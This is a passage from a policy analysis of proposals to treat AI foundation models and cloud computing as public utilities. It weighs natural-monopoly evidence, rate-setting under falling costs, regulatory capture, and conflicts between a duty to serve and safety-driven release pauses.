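Other supporters want more than neutrality. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck call for large AI systems to be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access". Someone would have to judge whether rates are reasonable, which a neutrality rule does not require. Huber and Buck also want a public jobs program for displaced workers. Their article opens with evidence that models might help novices make biological weapons. Cheap access would not reduce that danger and could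 increase it, so their proposal would also need safety rules.

A public option would put no new duty on private companies. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a government cloud that would compete with private ones and offer researchers affordable compute. They warn that the proposed National AI Research Resource, an American program to give researchers access to computing and data, could fail to provide an affordable alternative if it mostly bought services from the existing cloud companies. They also suggest a cloud cooperative owned by universities, nonprofits and government. *After the AI Crash* proposes a cheaper way to build a government cloud, using data centers left stranded by a collapse in AI investment. Harvard's Ash Center uses the term "public AI" for publicly owned compute, data and models combined with utility-style regulation of private firms.

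In June 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate in Michigan's Democratic primary for the U.S. Senate, went further and called for public ownership of existing AI companies as well as regulating them as public utilities (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies and a majority of board seats at frontier developers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up their controlling interests in such developers. The public's share of the profits would fund an annual payment to every American.

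Despite its utility label, the plan would neither require companies to serve all customers nor control their prices. Its ownership terms may even discourage low prices, because the annual payment would be larger if the companies charged more. The plan comes closest to licensing, which requires a company to get official permission to operate and is not on Narechania and Sitaraman's list of tools. El-Sayed would have a safety agency evaluate frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

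### The law as of December 2026

No federal statute or agency rule appears to have adopted any of these utility rules for foundation models or the cloud. The closest bill that Ramzanali and Rajan discuss, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2022, would have stopped large digital platforms from favoring their own products, but Congress did not pass it. It would probably have applied to some AI models, but only after the FTC and the Justice Department had designated a company's service as covered. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which El-Sayed built on, concerns ownership and would transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to the public.

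The FTC published a report on cloud partnerships in January 2025 but issued no rule. Ramzanali and Rajan think the agency could try to write one under its power over unfair methods of competition, but they expect a court fight and prefer a new statute. A ruling from the same month supports their view. A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality order, which had applied a similar duty to internet providers, because it found that the FCC lacked the authority to impose it.

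Congress has shown more interest in electricity. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies were responsible for making AI safe, while the AI-related bill he had scheduled for a vote that week dealt with data centers' power costs (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). State utility commissions also influence data centers, but only indirectly, through the rates and connections of the electric companies that supply them, as NYU's CSMaP explains in *The Hidden Regulators*. The European Union has gone further on switching cloud providers. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to customers moving to a competitor.

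## The case against, and the evidence on the disputed points

Most of these proposals assume that a few companies will keep their power over AI unless government acts. Critics dispute that assumption, mainly for foundation models, and doubt that utility rules would help even if it were correct.

### Is there a lasting monopoly?

The economic case for expecting a monopoly in AI is older than ChatGPT. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Tejas Narechania argued that training an application costs a great deal while answering each query costs little, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. This is close to Strassburg's test for time-sharing, a high ratio of fixed to variable cost. Narechania added that the first product on the market collects fresh data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*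 (Brookings, 2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that one company can also build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk 2024), a more formal study from RAND, set general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce a foundation model, and applied them to the market at the time. Ramzanali and Rajan cite it among works arguing that this market has features of a natural monopoly. The study came out a few months before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap model that nearly matched the best American ones.

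*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the main rebuttal, relies heavily on that release. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for a better model less than two years later. The $5 million excludes the research behind the method, but a company that copies the published method doesn't have to repeat that research. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would reduce the cost of a $100 million model to $12.5 million in two years. Open-weight developers tend to be about six months behind the leaders, so a leader can charge monopoly prices only for what its newest model does better.

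Goldstein and Salib also think training costs are small relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, a year of running ChatGPT at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve ChatGPT's users for $6 billion. Two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them, about 17 percent more, and the benefits of competition could easily be worth the difference.

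But one firm would still be cheaper than two, which is how Goldstein and Salib define natural monopoly, so their figures suggest a mild natural monopoly rather than none. The figures also leave out research, which Goldstein and Salib give as a main reason that leading developers lose money. If each firm had to spend another $5 billion a year on research, one firm would cost $11 billion and two would cost $17 billion, a difference of 55 percent. The strict definition may not be much use here. McNish (2026) calls natural monopoly under the usual theory "a unicorn" and proposes a five-part test for deciding what to regulate.

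Goldstein and Salib's answer on user data is stronger. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on having many users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

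Market shares support both sides. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI received half of business spending on access to models at the end of 2023, and that by 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. OpenAI had lost a large lead in two years, but three companies still had 88 percent of the market. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, is about 2,800, and the 2023 federal merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

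Chinese developers add to the competition. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that DeepSeek had caught the American companies unprepared. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk, so they had some reason to stress how far the models had spread, but little reason to praise the models. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Broader restrictions would remove some of the competition that Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on.

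OpenAI's loss of its lead is evidence against Ramzanali and Rajan's suggestion that short leads compound into lasting ones, but not against their worry about a "serial monopoly" of temporary leaders. Ramzanali and Rajan also say that models may become better than people at improving models, which could make a leader's advantage permanent. Market shares from 2023 to 2025 are weak evidence against that possibility, because developers' human researchers still did most of the work of improving models in those years.

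Early competition can also fade. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, sums up the three decades since the Act as "scale won". Congress tried to open telephone and cable markets to rivals, but mergers reassembled much of the old AT&T, and local cable operators combined into a few national companies. The commentary predicts that models will become more like a commodity and that developers will look for profits in applications, where customers find it harder to leave. If that happens, rules that cover only the sale of models will miss much of the companies' power.

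Cloud computing has to be considered separately from AI models. Goldstein and Salib leave it out of their analysis and agree that chips and the cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares the cloud to the railroads, which faced price regulation when they controlled 90 percent of coal transport. The comparison is too strong for a new customer, who can choose among three large providers, but it fits better once a customer has built its software around one of them. Sitaraman calls this a functional monopoly, in which high switching costs leave a buyer with one practical seller.

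Narechania and Sitaraman also make an argument that doesn't depend on prices. A cyberattack, a storm or an employee's mistake at one cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications, and their owners could not easily restart them elsewhere. This risk supports interoperability rules. The evidence for structural separation is weaker because designing chips, data centers and models together may improve performance. Narechania and Sitaraman are unsure whether those benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

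### Setting prices while costs fall

Rate regulation starts from what a company has already spent, which is a poor guide to prices when technology improves quickly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and writes that off over two years. Operating costs are $500 million a year, the permitted return is 10 percent, and the developer sells one quadrillion tokens a year. The standard rate formula gives these results:

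| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $500 million | $500 million |
| Depreciation | $500 million | $500 million |
| Return on undepreciated investment | $100 million | $50 million |
| Permitted revenue | $1.1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $1.10 | $1.05 |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A market price that began at $1.10 and fell that fast would be about $0.08 in year two. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports a slower decline in an OECD price index for language models, which fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. At that rate, the market price in year two would still be only about $0.55, half the permitted price.

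If customers can switch, the developer must charge less than the permitted price, and the regulation has no effect. If they can't, they may pay the permitted $1.05 for something worth far less. Raising the price to make up for lost customers would make matters worse. If half the sales disappeared in year two and costs stayed the same, the formula would double the permitted price to $2.10.

A regulator could write the model off faster. If customers repaid the whole $1 billion in year one, the price would be $1.60 that year and $0.50 the next. That drop would keep up with the slower decline but not the faster one. A regulator could also tie prices to an index, as some reformers proposed for electric companies around 1980, but it would have to choose between measures of the decline as far apart as twofold and 13-fold a year. Controlling the price of a token also wouldn't control the customer's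 bill, because AI agents use many more tokens per task. If the price halves while a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much.

Goldstein and Salib worry mainly that utility regulation would discourage innovation. Nobody knows which approach to AI will work best, so they want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulated return of 10 percent on one successful model would not cover two failures. The regulator could add the failures to the permitted costs, but then customers would pay for them.

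This problem affects the demand in Jacobin for "reasonable rates" and the rate regulation on Narechania and Sitaraman's list of tools. A nondiscrimination rule mostly avoids it, because the rule only compares what similar customers pay. If the price falls to $0.08, the developer only has to offer $0.08 to everyone in the same position. Structural separation also avoids the problem. The newest such proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, would split AI infrastructure from AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

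### Regulation as protection for incumbents

Economists have long worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Horace Gray wrote in 1940 that utility status would be "the haven of refuge for all aspiring monopolists" who could not secure a monopoly on their own. Western Union's plan to become the nation's information utility fits that description well.

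Alfred Kahn, who had chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board and helped deregulate the airlines, returned to Gray's article 42 years later in his own *The Passing of the Public Utility Concept*. He recalled that in the early 1970s the board refused for five years to consider any request for permission to fly new routes. In the 1960s, the FCC had restricted cable television to limit its competition with broadcasters. Kahn thought that the faster and less predictably an industry changed, the stronger the case for leaving it to competition, and he listed Computer II among the deregulations he welcomed.

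Kahn wanted to deregulate selectively, depending on how large and durable monopoly power was likely to be. Kahn worried about oil refiners that owned unregulated pipelines and used them to exploit independent producers. The complaint about cloud companies that compete with their own customers is similar. By Kahn's test, the case for regulating the cloud is stronger than the case for regulating models.

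Critics today apply the older argument to AI. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. A version in the Washington Examiner compares this to the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which it blames for entrenching large banks that could afford compliance departments.

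There is less direct evidence about AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about what capture might look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of Gray's concern. Interviews can identify ways companies might influence policy, but they can't show how often companies succeed.

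Sitaraman replies that because businesses can benefit from utility law, people mistake its purposes for capture. Some of its rules protect one business from another, and others help an industry grow. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a benefit to business as proof of capture, but it leaves open how to stop an agency from behaving like the Civil Aeronautics Board.

Whether regulation would help incumbents keep out competitors depends on the details of the proposal. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep out new airlines because they needed its permission to fly. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule gives no agency that power, although small developers would bear its compliance costs too. Jayapal's plan would require federal charters, and Abdul El-Sayed's would require safety approval before release. An incumbent that captured either process could use it to delay competitors.

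### Is access the right aim?

Some critics think utility law addresses the wrong problem with AI. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in the 2026 article *Public Utility for What?* that it deals mainly with who can use a service and on what terms, and largely leaves the company to decide how to design the service and where to get its inputs. Cohen uses electricity and water as examples. An electrical grid may run on coal, nuclear power, wind or sunlight, and a city's water may come from a river, an aquifer or a watershed hundreds of miles away. Every household could have service at a fair price while the power plants pollute the air or the aquifer runs dry. Separate environmental laws, such as the Clean Air Act, address much of that harm.

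Cohen is concerned about AI's training data, much of which comes from online platforms that collect data to predict behavior and encourage engagement. Cohen blames these datasets for models presenting fiction as fact and sometimes producing antisocial content. Equal access would give everyone the same faulty model. Cohen still supports wider access to computing power, but warns that it could deepen dependence on huge data centers.

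Utility law does sometimes apply to inputs. Kahn notes that a 1978 federal law required electric companies to buy power from small hydroelectric plants and other independent producers. But the law did this by creating a market for that power, the kind of remedy Cohen considers too narrow. Cohen also predicts that more data and more powerful models will almost certainly make the faults worse. This is less convincing, because reinforcement learning now shapes much of how models behave.

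A duty to serve raises a different problem when the service may be dangerous. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A law entitling every customer to the best available model would conflict with that decision. But traditional common carriers had to provide only the services they offered to the public, so even a strict version of that duty might not cover an unreleased model.

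Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would probably allow a complete pause, because a developer that withholds a model from everyone treats all customers alike. A partial release would be harder to justify. If Anthropic gave a new model to a few security companies, or used it in Claude Code, while refusing it to other coding companies, it would have to show that the excluded companies were not "similarly situated" or that an exception applied.

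The exception for malicious activity and security incidents seems meant to cover fear of misuse, despite its faulty wording. It fits less well if the developer fears that the model itself will behave dangerously when an honest customer uses it. A clearer safety exception would cover that fear, but a developer could then describe a commercial refusal as a safety measure. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it cited limited capacity and its rivalry with OpenAI. Under a broad safety exception, a company in that position would have a reason to cite safety instead.

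The Brookings commentary would make access "subject to national security and safety protections" but put nondiscrimination before safety evaluation, on the grounds that nobody can audit a system they can't examine. However, an auditor can examine a model before any customer has access to it. If a model may be dangerous, safety testing should come first, and an outside evaluator could also check whether the developer's reason for withholding it was genuine.
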